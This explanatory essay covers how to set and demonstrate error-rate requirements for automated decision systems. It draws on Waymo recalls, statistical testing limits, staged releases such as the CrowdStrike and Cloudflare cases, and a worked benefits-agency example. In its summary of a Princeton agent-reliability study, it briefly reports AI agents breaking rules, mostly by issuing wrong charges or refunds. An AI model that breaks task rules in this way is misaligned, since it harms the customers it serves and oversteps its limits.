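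At least one of the later incidents had a different cause. On 12 January 2026 a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus, and its software prompted a remote worker to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No" and the car drove past, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the federal accident investigators. Five other vehicles passed the same bus. Waymo could correct its own procedures across the fleet, but there was no equivalent way to correct the drivers of the other five vehicles.

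In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the repair was adequate, because most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025. This doesn't prove that the repair failed, since the period after the repair was about six times as long as the period between the first known event and the repair. Most incidents could fall in the later period even if they had become half as frequent. Waymo told Reuters that it had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

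Waymo responded to flooding much faster. On 20 April 2026, an empty car detected deep water on a road with a 40 mph speed limit, slowed but still drove in. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo restricted the whole fleet the same day, using weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from places at high risk of flooding. These restrictions didn't repair the software, and NHTSA asked for an amended report describing a remedy. In May, Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

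NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 cars that entered freeway roadworks, 12 of them on two days. Five drove past closure signs in Phoenix on 19 April, and seven drove between cones around San Francisco on 18 May. After the Phoenix events, Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' response to closures, but the cars around San Francisco entered in a different way. Waymo restricted freeway driving again on 19 May, then updated the fleet between 16 and 29 June.

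In November, three Waymo cars drove into an active freeway closure near Burlingame, California. On 11 November, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles banned the company's driverless cars from all California freeways, citing "recurring incursions" into roadworks despite earlier corrections. Waymo stopped freeway driving nationwide and filed another recall on 19 November. The company was still working on the remedy, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

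Once Waymo had these repairs ready, they reached the whole fleet within two weeks. Finding a correction that covered every way a car could make the same mistake was harder. A single type of error, such as entering roadworks, may have many different causes, and each repair addresses only those that engineers have understood.

Restrictions were faster because Waymo didn't need to understand the cause before imposing them. Similarly, if a benefits agency's system wrongly decided applications from people with two employers, the agency could send all such applications to staff that day and correct the model later. It would need to know which cases were at risk and have enough staff to handle them.

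### Past victims, suppliers and new faults

A correction changes only later decisions, so people wronged in the clustered system's bad year would still face the long wait for an appeal. But the agency could run the corrected system on all its past cases and give staff a list of those where the answer changed, so that people wouldn't have to discover the error and appeal.

An agency can redo past decisions correctly only if it has stored the original inputs, as Mullainathan recommends, and those inputs contain the right information. Recalculating Robodebt debts from the same annual figures could not have established what people owed. Correcting a record also cannot undo the years that convicted postmasters spent in prison.

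The organisation that makes the decisions may not control the model. In Mullainathan's study, his team offered health systems free help to build an unbiased replacement, and many accepted, but each had to choose to do so. An agency that uses a commercial model may have to ask the supplier for a correction that other customers don't need or want. If the supplier lets customers stay on an old version, an agency can avoid new faults for a while, but it also has to wait for new repairs.

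The more often an operator updates a system, the less likely each update must be to introduce a serious fault. If a harm limit allows a 1 in 1,000 chance of a very bad year and the operator updates the system every week, each update can have only about a 1 in 52,000 chance of introducing a fault that causes such a year. With one update a year, the permitted chance is 1 in 1,000, but known errors may remain for months. An operator can ease this conflict by releasing urgent repairs immediately, grouping the rest, and trying each update on a small share of cases first.

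## How much testing would show that the requirement is met?

A system that makes no errors in 1,000 test cases may still have an error rate of 0.1%. If the cases are independent and the error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n cases is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. For 1,000 cases and an error rate of 0.1%, that chance is about 37%.

An error-free test is strong evidence only if a worse system would rarely pass it. A system with error rate p has a probability of about e^(−np) of making no errors in n independent cases. This probability is 5% when np = ln 20, which is almost exactly 3, so a system with an error rate above about 3/n would pass less than 5% of the time. If a system does pass, its error rate is therefore below about 3/n with 95% confidence. This is known as the rule of three.

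The strictest rate in the beta-binomial example, 0.0000053, therefore takes about 565,000 error-free cases to demonstrate. A test that allows one error needs about 895,000.

A system that just meets the requirement will usually fail the test, because it has only a 5% chance of making no errors. To have a 90% chance of passing, a system needs a true error rate about 28 times lower than the requirement allows. Allowing one error in the longer test reduces that margin to about nine times.

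Someone also has to determine whether each answer is right. If an expert needs 20 minutes per case, checking 565,000 cases takes about 188,000 hours, or more than 100 years of full-time work. An expert who recognises only half of the errors would have to check twice as many cases.

### Test cases that come in groups

Test cases are often related, for example when many payslips come from one employer. In the earlier variance formula, correlation multiplies the variance for a group of m cases by a factor called the design effect:

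1 + (m − 1)ρ

Dividing the number of test cases by the design effect gives the approximate number of independent cases that would be equally informative. Suppose the 565,000 cases are payslips from 565 employers, 1,000 from each, with a correlation of 0.05 between errors on payslips from the same employer. The design effect is about 51, so the test is only as informative as about 11,000 independent cases. Even if the test finds no errors, it shows only that the error rate is below about 0.00027, which is 51 times the required rate.

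The loss is easier to see if each fault affects one employer's payslip format and makes 5% of that employer's cases wrong. Testers would find about 50 errors among an affected employer's 1,000 payslips, though a much smaller sample would have revealed the fault. A test that finds no errors shows that fewer than about three employers in 565 have such a fault, so the upper limit on the overall error rate is 5% of that share, which is again 0.00027. Testing ten payslips from each of 56,500 employers would give as much evidence as about 390,000 independent cases.

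### Why one release is only one observation

All the cases tested on one release also form a group, because a shared fault can affect any of them. In the beta-binomial example, every pair of cases in a year has an error correlation of 0.001, so testing within a single year is equivalent to testing at most about 1,000 independent cases. A system with an error rate of 0.0001, about 19 times the required rate, has a 53% chance of making no errors in 565,000 cases in one year. Yet it would exceed the limit of 1,100 errors in about one year in 50, while the requirement allows this in only one year in 1,000.

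In the shared-fault model, the operator needs to know how often a release carries a serious fault. Testing one release, however thoroughly, provides one observation. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that at most one release in 1,000 carries such a fault takes about 3,000 fault-free releases. At one release a week, that would take about 58 years. The releases would also have to be comparable, which is unlikely if engineers keep changing the software for decades.

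Testing each release is still worthwhile because it can find a large fault before the release goes into use. With a million cases a year, a fault that breaks the limit of 1,100 on its own must spoil more than 0.11% of cases. A random sample of about 6,300 cases has a 99.9% chance of including at least one of its errors. The test works only if the sampled cases resemble real ones and testers recognise the error as part of a pattern. It also can't reveal a fault that arises later, such as the routing error that sent some of Claude's requests to the wrong servers.

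### The limits for safety-critical software

Two papers from 1993 address how to demonstrate the reliability that aircraft software needs. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system that may fail at most once in a billion ten-hour flights. At that rate, testers would wait on average more than a million years for the first failure if they ran one copy, and 114 years if they ran 10,000.

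Fixing bugs as testing finds them doesn't avoid the problem. Butler and Finelli took data from six programs and extrapolated how many bugs programmers would have to remove to reach this target. Finding just the last of those bugs would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years of testing, depending on the program.

These times are so long partly because flight software makes about ten decisions a second. If a system makes only one decision a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the million years of testing shrink to 1.3 years. Casework is closer to this slower system, because a computer taking one second per case could process 565,000 stored cases in a week. But Butler and Finelli note that testers must also determine whether each answer is correct, which often takes much longer than producing it.

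The second paper estimates what a clean test should lead an observer to expect. Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, start with someone who has no prior opinion about a program's failure rate. After a time t₀ without a failure, the chance of surviving a further time t is:

t₀/(t₀ + t)

The program thus has an even chance of running for another t₀ without failing. Similarly, someone who knew only that a system had decided 565,000 cases correctly should expect an even chance of an error in the next 565,000. An observer can be much more confident only if they start with strong beliefs about the system, and those beliefs need their own evidence.

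What testers can show depends on the system and the available evidence, and neither result sets one limit for all software. In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini reject the common claim that their original paper set a fixed numerical limit. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, likewise argues that software reliability can be quantified in at least one meaningful case, though doing so is probably not practical in every case.

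Littlewood and Strigini add that faster computers have made very long simulated tests practical. The main doubt is then whether the simulation is realistic and the method of judging answers is right. This severely constrains tests of an automated caseworker, because an answer key with one mistake in 1,000 would produce about 565 apparent errors in a test that allows none.

### How far would driverless cars have to drive?

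Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, applied the exact version of the rule of three to driverless cars. To show with confidence C that a car's chance of getting through a mile without a failure is at least R, it has to drive this many failure-free miles:

n = ln(1 − C)/ln(R)

Traffic crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven in 2013. Driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. To show that they are 20% safer, with an 80% chance of detecting that difference, they would have to drive about 11 billion miles. At the time, Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles.

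Fleets are now much larger. If each of the 3,871 cars in Waymo's recall over freeway roadworks drove 100 miles a day, they would cover 275 million miles in about two years, but 11 billion miles would still take about 80 years. Injuries are more common than deaths, so showing a 20% improvement in reported injuries takes 161 million miles, or about 14 months for this fleet.

Even these times are optimistic, because the calculation assumes that miles are independent and that the software doesn't change. Waymo's roadworks incidents came in clusters, and two years of driving would cover many software releases. The total would therefore combine results from different versions, and a fault in the newest one might have had only a few days to appear.

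Engineers disagree about how useful the calculation still is. In an exchange on a safety mailing list, Phil Koopman called the RAND paper dated and pointed to later work on the limits of such calculations. Ladkin (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that its questions and answers were both still current. The arithmetic still holds, but a larger fleet has made the easiest of its targets reachable, and meeting that target would provide little evidence about the next release.

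### Are AI agents becoming more reliable?

AI agents are much further from such targets than cars are. Rabanser and colleagues, the Princeton group whose study found that reliability had improved less than accuracy, divided reliability into four dimensions:

| Dimension | What the researchers measured | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs of a task give the same result, take similar steps and cost about the same | Success still varied between runs, even for the newest models |
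| Robustness | How much accuracy falls when tools fail, data formats change or someone rewords the instructions | Most models handled failures and format changes well, but many were sensitive to rewording |
| Predictability | Whether an agent's stated confidence matches its results | Confidence became more accurate on average, but did not always separate successes from failures better |
| Safety | How often an agent breaks rules, and how much harm results | Recent models broke fewer rules, and wrong charges or refunds were the most common violation |

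They scored the consistency of success on each task as (2s − 1)², where s is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that passes three of five runs scores 0.04, while one that passes all five or fails all five scores 1, so the score measures consistency separately from accuracy. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to attempt a task.

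The models ranged from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Overall reliability, an average that leaves out safety, rose moderately on simulated customer service and barely on general assistant tasks such as web research. The study used an AI judge for safety and only one agent design for each benchmark, so another design might give different results. It also can't show whether models released since mid-2026 have closed the gap.

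Even an agent that passed all 165 general tasks would have shown only that its error rate on such tasks was below about 1.8%. Repeating each task five times helps measure consistency but adds no new kinds of task.

Mistakes in the test matter too. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in the customer service benchmark, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. Models were noticeably more accurate on those 26 than on the full set, and their confidence matched their results better.

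### What can partly replace more test cases?

Testers can deliberately vary the test cases to examine rare situations without waiting for them. Suppose people with two employers make up 0.1% of applicants. If a system decides 3,000 different cases of this kind without an error, its error rate on them is below about 0.1%, so such applicants add at most one error per million cases overall. Showing this with randomly chosen applicants would take about three million cases. Testers can also copy the Princeton group, which reworded every task in five ways and made tools fail 20% of the time.

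However, testers can only vary what they think of, and a change in the law could make a rare type of case common. Variations on one case also tend to fail together. If the correlation between their failures is 0.05, testing 1,000 versions of one application gives only about as much information as testing 20 independent cases.

**Shadow operation** means running the system on real cases while people continue to make the decisions. Experts need to examine only the cases where the system and the people disagree. If clerks are wrong on 1% of yes-or-no cases and the system is almost always right, 565,000 cases produce about 5,650 disagreements. At 20 minutes each, examining the disagreements takes about one year of full-time work, while examining every case would take more than 100 years.

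As with any second check, mistakes that clerks and the system share go unnoticed. A shadow system's decisions also have no consequences, so applicants have no reason to search for its weaknesses.

**Earlier releases** provide evidence about how often a developer introduces serious faults. Littlewood and Strigini show that if a method has succeeded n times out of n, an observer with no prior opinion should put the chance of another success at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After 50 fault-free releases, that observer should still put the chance of a fault in the next at one in 52. The formula assumes that every release has the same chance of success, but they know of no convincing measure of how similar two software products are. Fault-free earlier releases and a failure-free test of the new one together justify more confidence than either alone, though Littlewood and Strigini don't expect a dramatic gain.

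**Structural arguments** rely on how a system is built. For example, a simple program could stop every new release after its first 1,000 cases until auditors approve it. The release could then make at most 1,000 wrong decisions before the audit, and engineers can check this small program much more thoroughly than a language model. But a proof that the limit holds can contain mistakes, and it applies to a formal description of the system, which may not match the real one. If the real program counts cases separately on each of ten servers, 10,000 cases could get through before the audit.

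The claim that two components fail independently is especially hard to test. Butler and Finelli imagine programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If their failures were independent, two would fail together about once in ten billion hours. If they actually failed together once in ten million hours, testers could run them for 100 years and probably never see a joint failure.

Designers can also avoid depending on reliability that nobody can demonstrate. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidelines under which designers could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that needed more protection had to get it from separate safety equipment.

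## How is a required error rate worked out for a given job?

Suppose a benefits agency plans to automate two million claims a year, or 8,000 on each of 250 working days. It can work out a required error rate in six steps: define a wrong decision, set a harm limit, list the shared faults, estimate how long each would last, solve for the error rate, and compare the result with the staff who do the job now. The agency's figures are invented.

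### How many wrong decisions are too many?

The agency counts a decision as wrong if a trained reviewer with the complete file would change the outcome or alter the payment by more than $20. A wrong decision counts as soon as it takes effect, even if someone corrects it later. The definition has to cover wrong refusals as well as overpayments, or the system could meet the limit by refusing every doubtful claim.

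The agency bases the limit on how many wrong decisions it can repair. Twelve staff who each correct two cases a day can repair 6,000 a year, so the limit is 6,000 wrong decisions a year. The agency accepts a 1% chance each year of exceeding it. That 1% is a separate choice, which depends on how much harm a backlog would do and what it would cost to make one less likely. Google's *Embracing Risk*, a guide for engineers who run large computer services, treats the tolerable level of risk as the same kind of choice. It counts two costs of extra reliability, spare equipment and engineers' time that could have gone into other work.

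### Which faults could reach many claims?

The list of sources of shared faults should include every change that affects many claims at once, such as new software, a new payment threshold or a different source of income data. Google's *Canarying Releases* attributes most of the company's incidents to new software or new settings. The list should also include repairs. In August 2025 Anthropic removed a workaround because it believed it had fixed the underlying problem, and the removal exposed a deeper bug.

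The example has only one kind of shared fault, to keep the arithmetic simple. The agency releases a new version four times a year, and each release has a 10% chance of a fault that makes 5% of claims wrong. Scattered errors affect another 0.01% of claims, or 200 a year.

An agency could estimate the 10% from its change failure rate, the number of failed releases divided by the total. DORA, a research programme on software delivery, found that this measure behaved differently from its others (RedMonk, 2025). In 2024 it added a second measure, based on how many releases are unplanned responses to problems in live use. Both measures miss faults that nobody noticed. They also need a long record. Four failures in 40 releases suggest a rate of 10%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 24%, and this agency would take ten years to make 40 releases.

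### How long would a fault last?

The agency's auditors check 80 random claims a day and recognise 80% of the errors they see. They therefore catch about three of the fault's errors a day, and the agency acts once they have caught three. By the earlier audit formula, the system makes about 375 wrong decisions before the third is caught. The agency then takes five days to stop the fault, which adds 2,000 more, so each fault causes about 2,400 wrong decisions in total.

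Five days may be optimistic. The six faulty changes that Anthropic described in 2025 and 2026 took between four days and about six weeks to correct on every platform. Only two ended within the roughly eight calendar days that the example assumes. The agency does have one advantage, which is that its auditors can open any file, while Anthropic's privacy rules limited which conversations its engineers could read.

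The auditors may also miss a fault completely, for instance if they misread a rule in the same way as the system. The fault would then be found only through appeals. If that took 125 working days, it would spoil 50,000 claims.

### Solving for the error rate

If each fault spoils 2,400 claims, two faults in a year bring the total to about 5,000 and a third takes it over the limit. The chance that at least three of the four releases are faulty is 0.37%. Allowing for faults that the auditors catch late raises the chance of exceeding the limit to about 0.4%, which is still below 1%.

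If each fault spoils 50,000 claims, a single one breaks the limit. At least one of the four releases is faulty in 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%, of years. To bring this down to 1%, the fault chance per release, q, has to satisfy:

1 − (1 − q)⁴ = 0.01

This gives a q of about 0.25%, forty times lower than the assumed 10%. (The calculation counts all of a fault's errors in the year of the release that caused it.)

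| Situation | Highest fault chance per release | Required error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Scattered errors only | No shared faults | 0.29% |
| Each fault spoils about 2,400 claims | 14% | 0.08% |
| Each fault spoils 50,000 claims | 0.25% | 0.035% |

The required error rates in the last two rows differ by a factor of about two, but the permitted chances of a serious fault differ by a factor of more than 50. A contract that specified only an error rate would therefore leave out most of the requirement. The contract should also specify how often a release may carry a serious fault and how quickly the agency must be able to stop one.

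Quick detection also makes the requirement much easier to demonstrate. To show with 95% confidence that the fault chance is at most 14%, the agency needs 20 fault-free releases in a row, which would take five years. Showing that it is at most 0.25% takes about 1,200 releases, or 300 years.

### Which assumption matters most?

Each row of this table makes one assumption twice as unfavourable and leaves the others unchanged:

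| Assumption | Change | Years in which the limit is exceeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.4% |
| Time to stop the system | 5 to 10 days | 5.2% |
| Share of claims that a fault spoils | 5% to 10% | 5.2% |
| Releases a year | 4 to 8 | 3.9% |
| Fault chance per release | 10% to 20% | 2.8% |
| Audits a day | 80 to 40 | 1.7% |
| Share of errors that auditors recognise | 80% to 40% | 1.7% |
| Similar errors needed before the agency acts | 3 to 6 | 1.5% |
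| Scattered error rate | 0.01% to 0.02% | 0.4% |

The scattered error rate is the easiest figure to measure before launch, but it hardly matters here. The time taken to stop the system matters much more, and even one extra day would raise the chance of exceeding the limit to 1.3%. The risk rises in steps as each fault spoils more claims, because it depends mainly on how many faults it takes to pass the limit of 6,000. It takes three faults if each spoils fewer than about 2,900 claims, two if each spoils more than that, and one if it spoils more than 5,800.

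Some of these assumptions could also be wrong by more than a factor of two. A fault could cause wrong decisions on every claim instead of 5% of them. Auditors would notice within an hour, but the system would make 40,000 wrong decisions in the five days it took to stop it.

Two further assumptions are easy to overlook. The first is that one faulty release doesn't make another more likely. Suppose each release has a 20% chance of being faulty in half of all years, perhaps when the team is short of staff, and no chance in the other half. The average chance is still 10%, but the agency exceeds its limit in 1.4% of years.

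The second is that auditors can recognise every kind of fault. If one fault in ten escapes them and lasts 125 days, the agency exceeds its limit in 4.2% of years. To keep that to 1% of years, no more than about 1.5% of faults can escape in this way. An agency would struggle to show that the share is so low, so this assumption may be the weakest part of the calculation.

### Do the clerks meet the same limit?

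For a fair comparison, the same auditors should review the clerks' past decisions, using the same definition of a wrong decision. Suppose they find scattered errors in 0.2% of claims, or 4,000 a year. Suppose also that the clerks get new guidance once a year, and that there is a 10% chance that a quarter of them misapply it to 5% of their claims and nobody notices for 60 working days. That would add 6,000 wrong decisions.

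| Who decides | Average wrong decisions a year | Years over the limit | Total in a typical year over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks | 4,600 | 10% | 10,000 |
| System, faults stopped in about six days | 1,150 | 0.4% | 7,300 |
| System, faults last 125 days | 20,200 | 34% | 50,200 |
| System, faults last 125 days but affect only 1% of releases | 2,200 | 3.9% | 50,200 |

The system in the last row makes fewer than half as many errors as the clerks and exceeds the limit less often. But when it does exceed the limit, the repair team needs more than eight years to correct the errors, compared with less than two when the clerks exceed it. The agency should therefore compare how far the limit is exceeded as well as how often. It also shouldn't reject a system just for missing a limit that its clerks miss more often and by as much.

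### What makes the requirement easier to meet?

The agency can reduce the harm from each fault without making faults rarer. The table applies one measure at a time to a fault that spoils 5% of claims:

| Measure | Wrong decisions per fault that take effect | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| 80 audits a day, five days to stop | 2,400 | About four full-time auditors |
| 160 audits a day, five days to stop | 2,200 | About four more auditors |
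| Automatic stop within half a day of the third catch | 575 | Some needless stops |
| Trial of each release on 5% of claims | 120 | Slower repairs |
| Refusals take effect after ten working days | Almost none, if the fault causes wrong refusals | Extra payments to people who don't qualify |

### Staged release and the CrowdStrike update

In a staged release, a new version handles a small share of cases first and reaches the rest only if nothing goes wrong. Engineers call the first stage a canary. Google gives the example of a version that fails on 20% of requests but receives only 5% of them, so it raises the overall failure rate by one percentage point.

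The CrowdStrike outage of 2024 is an example of what can happen without this step. On 19 July, CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers running its Falcon security software, and they crashed. The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). By then it had affected an estimated 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). Withdrawing the update didn't repair machines that had already crashed, and Microsoft had to publish instructions for fixing them by hand. Ten days later, about 99% of the usual number of Windows machines were back online.

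CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between two parts of the product. One part was built to take 21 pieces of information, but the other supplied only 20. The tests and earlier updates accepted any value in the 21st field, so the software never read it. The July update was the first to require a particular value there. When the software checked for that value, it read past the end of its data and the computer crashed.

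CrowdStrike listed the success of four earlier updates of the same kind among its reasons for releasing this one. Four successes are weak evidence, because by Littlewood and Strigini's formula, an observer with no other information should still have put the chance of the next update failing at one in six.

CrowdStrike released its main software in stages, first to its own staff and then to early adopters, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. But the company treated the July update as a change of settings, so it sent the update to all customers at once. If it had started with a random 1% of the affected machines and noticed the crashes before going further, about 85,000 machines would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. It probably would have noticed in time, because crashes are easy to detect.

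CrowdStrike now sends such updates to gradually larger groups and watches for problems before each expansion, its vice president Adam Meyers told a US House subcommittee (SecurityWeek). CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025) adds that customers can set a slower schedule for their most important machines or keep them on a chosen version of the settings. The software can also detect repeated crashes and switch the computer to a safe mode. Customers who delay updates go without the newest protection, and CrowdStrike sends out 10 to 12 such updates a day in response to new threats (CRN's *CrowdStrike Exec*).

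The internet company Cloudflare made the same mistake more than a year later. It released software in stages but sent settings changes to its whole network within seconds. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) attributes two outages in late 2025 to this gap, the first of which began with an automatic update to a machine-learning model that identifies bots. In 2026 Cloudflare reported that most of its internal settings changes now go out in stages too. It believes the first fault would now affect only a small percentage of traffic. Staging doesn't have to be slow, since one Cloudflare system started more than 50 staged releases in a week.

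Wrong benefits decisions are harder to notice than crashes. Anthropic also tries changes on small groups first, yet its 2025 faults got through unnoticed. In the claims example, a trial on 5% of claims covers 400 a day. If the auditors keep sampling from all 8,000, they see only about four trial claims a day, and a ten-day trial has a 22% chance of producing the three catches the agency needs. If they check only trial claims, they will almost certainly find the fault, usually on the first or second day, but nobody audits the old version during the trial.

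The trial claims should be a random sample. Cloudflare tries some changes on its free customers first, but a benefits agency that always tried new versions in one region would expose the same people to every fault. A trial in a quiet month could also miss types of claim that arrive at other times of year.

A trial delays improvements as well as faults. If a release corrects an error that affects 0.1% of claims, a ten-day trial allows about 76 wrong decisions that an immediate release would have prevented. But the trial prevents about 225 wrong decisions on average by limiting the effect of any new faults. It is therefore worthwhile unless the release corrects an error that affects more than about 0.3% of claims, in which case the agency could shorten the trial.

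Staged release doesn't protect against faults that auditors can't recognise. If 5% of faults pass the trial unnoticed and last 125 days, the agency exceeds its limit in about 2% of years, however small the trial is.

### Stops, caps and reversible decisions

An automatic stop avoids the days of delay while managers decide what to do. Cloudflare's system, for example, can withdraw a release without waiting for a person. The agency's software could suspend automated decisions whenever auditors record three similar errors within five working days.

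The scattered error rate matters more here because scattered errors can cause false alarms. Even if all scattered errors looked alike, at a rate of 0.01% this rule would stop the system needlessly only about once in 1,000 years. At 0.1%, it would do so about every year and a half, and at 1%, almost every week. Google warns that operators may disable or ignore a check that raises too many false alarms.

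A cap limits how many decisions of one kind the system can make before it has to stop. Suppose it normally refuses 800 claims a day, and a fault adds 400 wrong refusals. With a cap of 1,000 refusals a day, the system would stop on the first day, after about 330 wrong refusals. The cap works even if auditors would have approved every refusal, so it can catch some faults they would miss. It can't detect a fault that leaves the number of refusals unchanged, such as one that underpays people, and an unusually busy day could trigger it when there is no fault.

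Delaying the effect of a decision gives the agency time to reverse it. In the example, the agency stops a fault after about six working days, so none of the wrong refusals caused by the fault would take effect if people kept their existing payments for ten. But if all 200,000 refusals a year ended a payment of $30 per working day, the ten extra days would cost $60 million a year. Applying the delay only to refusals in the first ten days after each release would cut the cost to $9.6 million. Demands for repayment are much cheaper to delay, because the agency just receives the money later.

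### Keeping an older version or some clerks

It is easier to order a system stopped if something else can decide the claims. The cheapest alternative is usually the previous version of the system. Google describes keeping two complete copies, one in use and one on standby, so that engineers can undo a release by sending traffic back to the old copy. This takes twice the computing resources. However, the old version may not reflect a recent change in the law, and it will repeat the error if the fault lies in data that both versions use.

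Clerks can work from other evidence, such as a phone call to an employer, but they cost more. If each clerk decides 20 claims a day and costs $60,000 a year, replacing the system completely would take 400 clerks and $24 million a year. Keeping 40 clerks would cost $2.4 million a year and cover a tenth of the claims, which might be enough for the most urgent ones. The rest of the time, they could handle difficult claims to stay in practice.

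With 40 clerks and no older version to fall back on, a five-day stop leaves 36,000 claims waiting. If the fault is real, the stop prevents 2,000 wrong decisions, so 18 people wait for each wrong decision it prevents.
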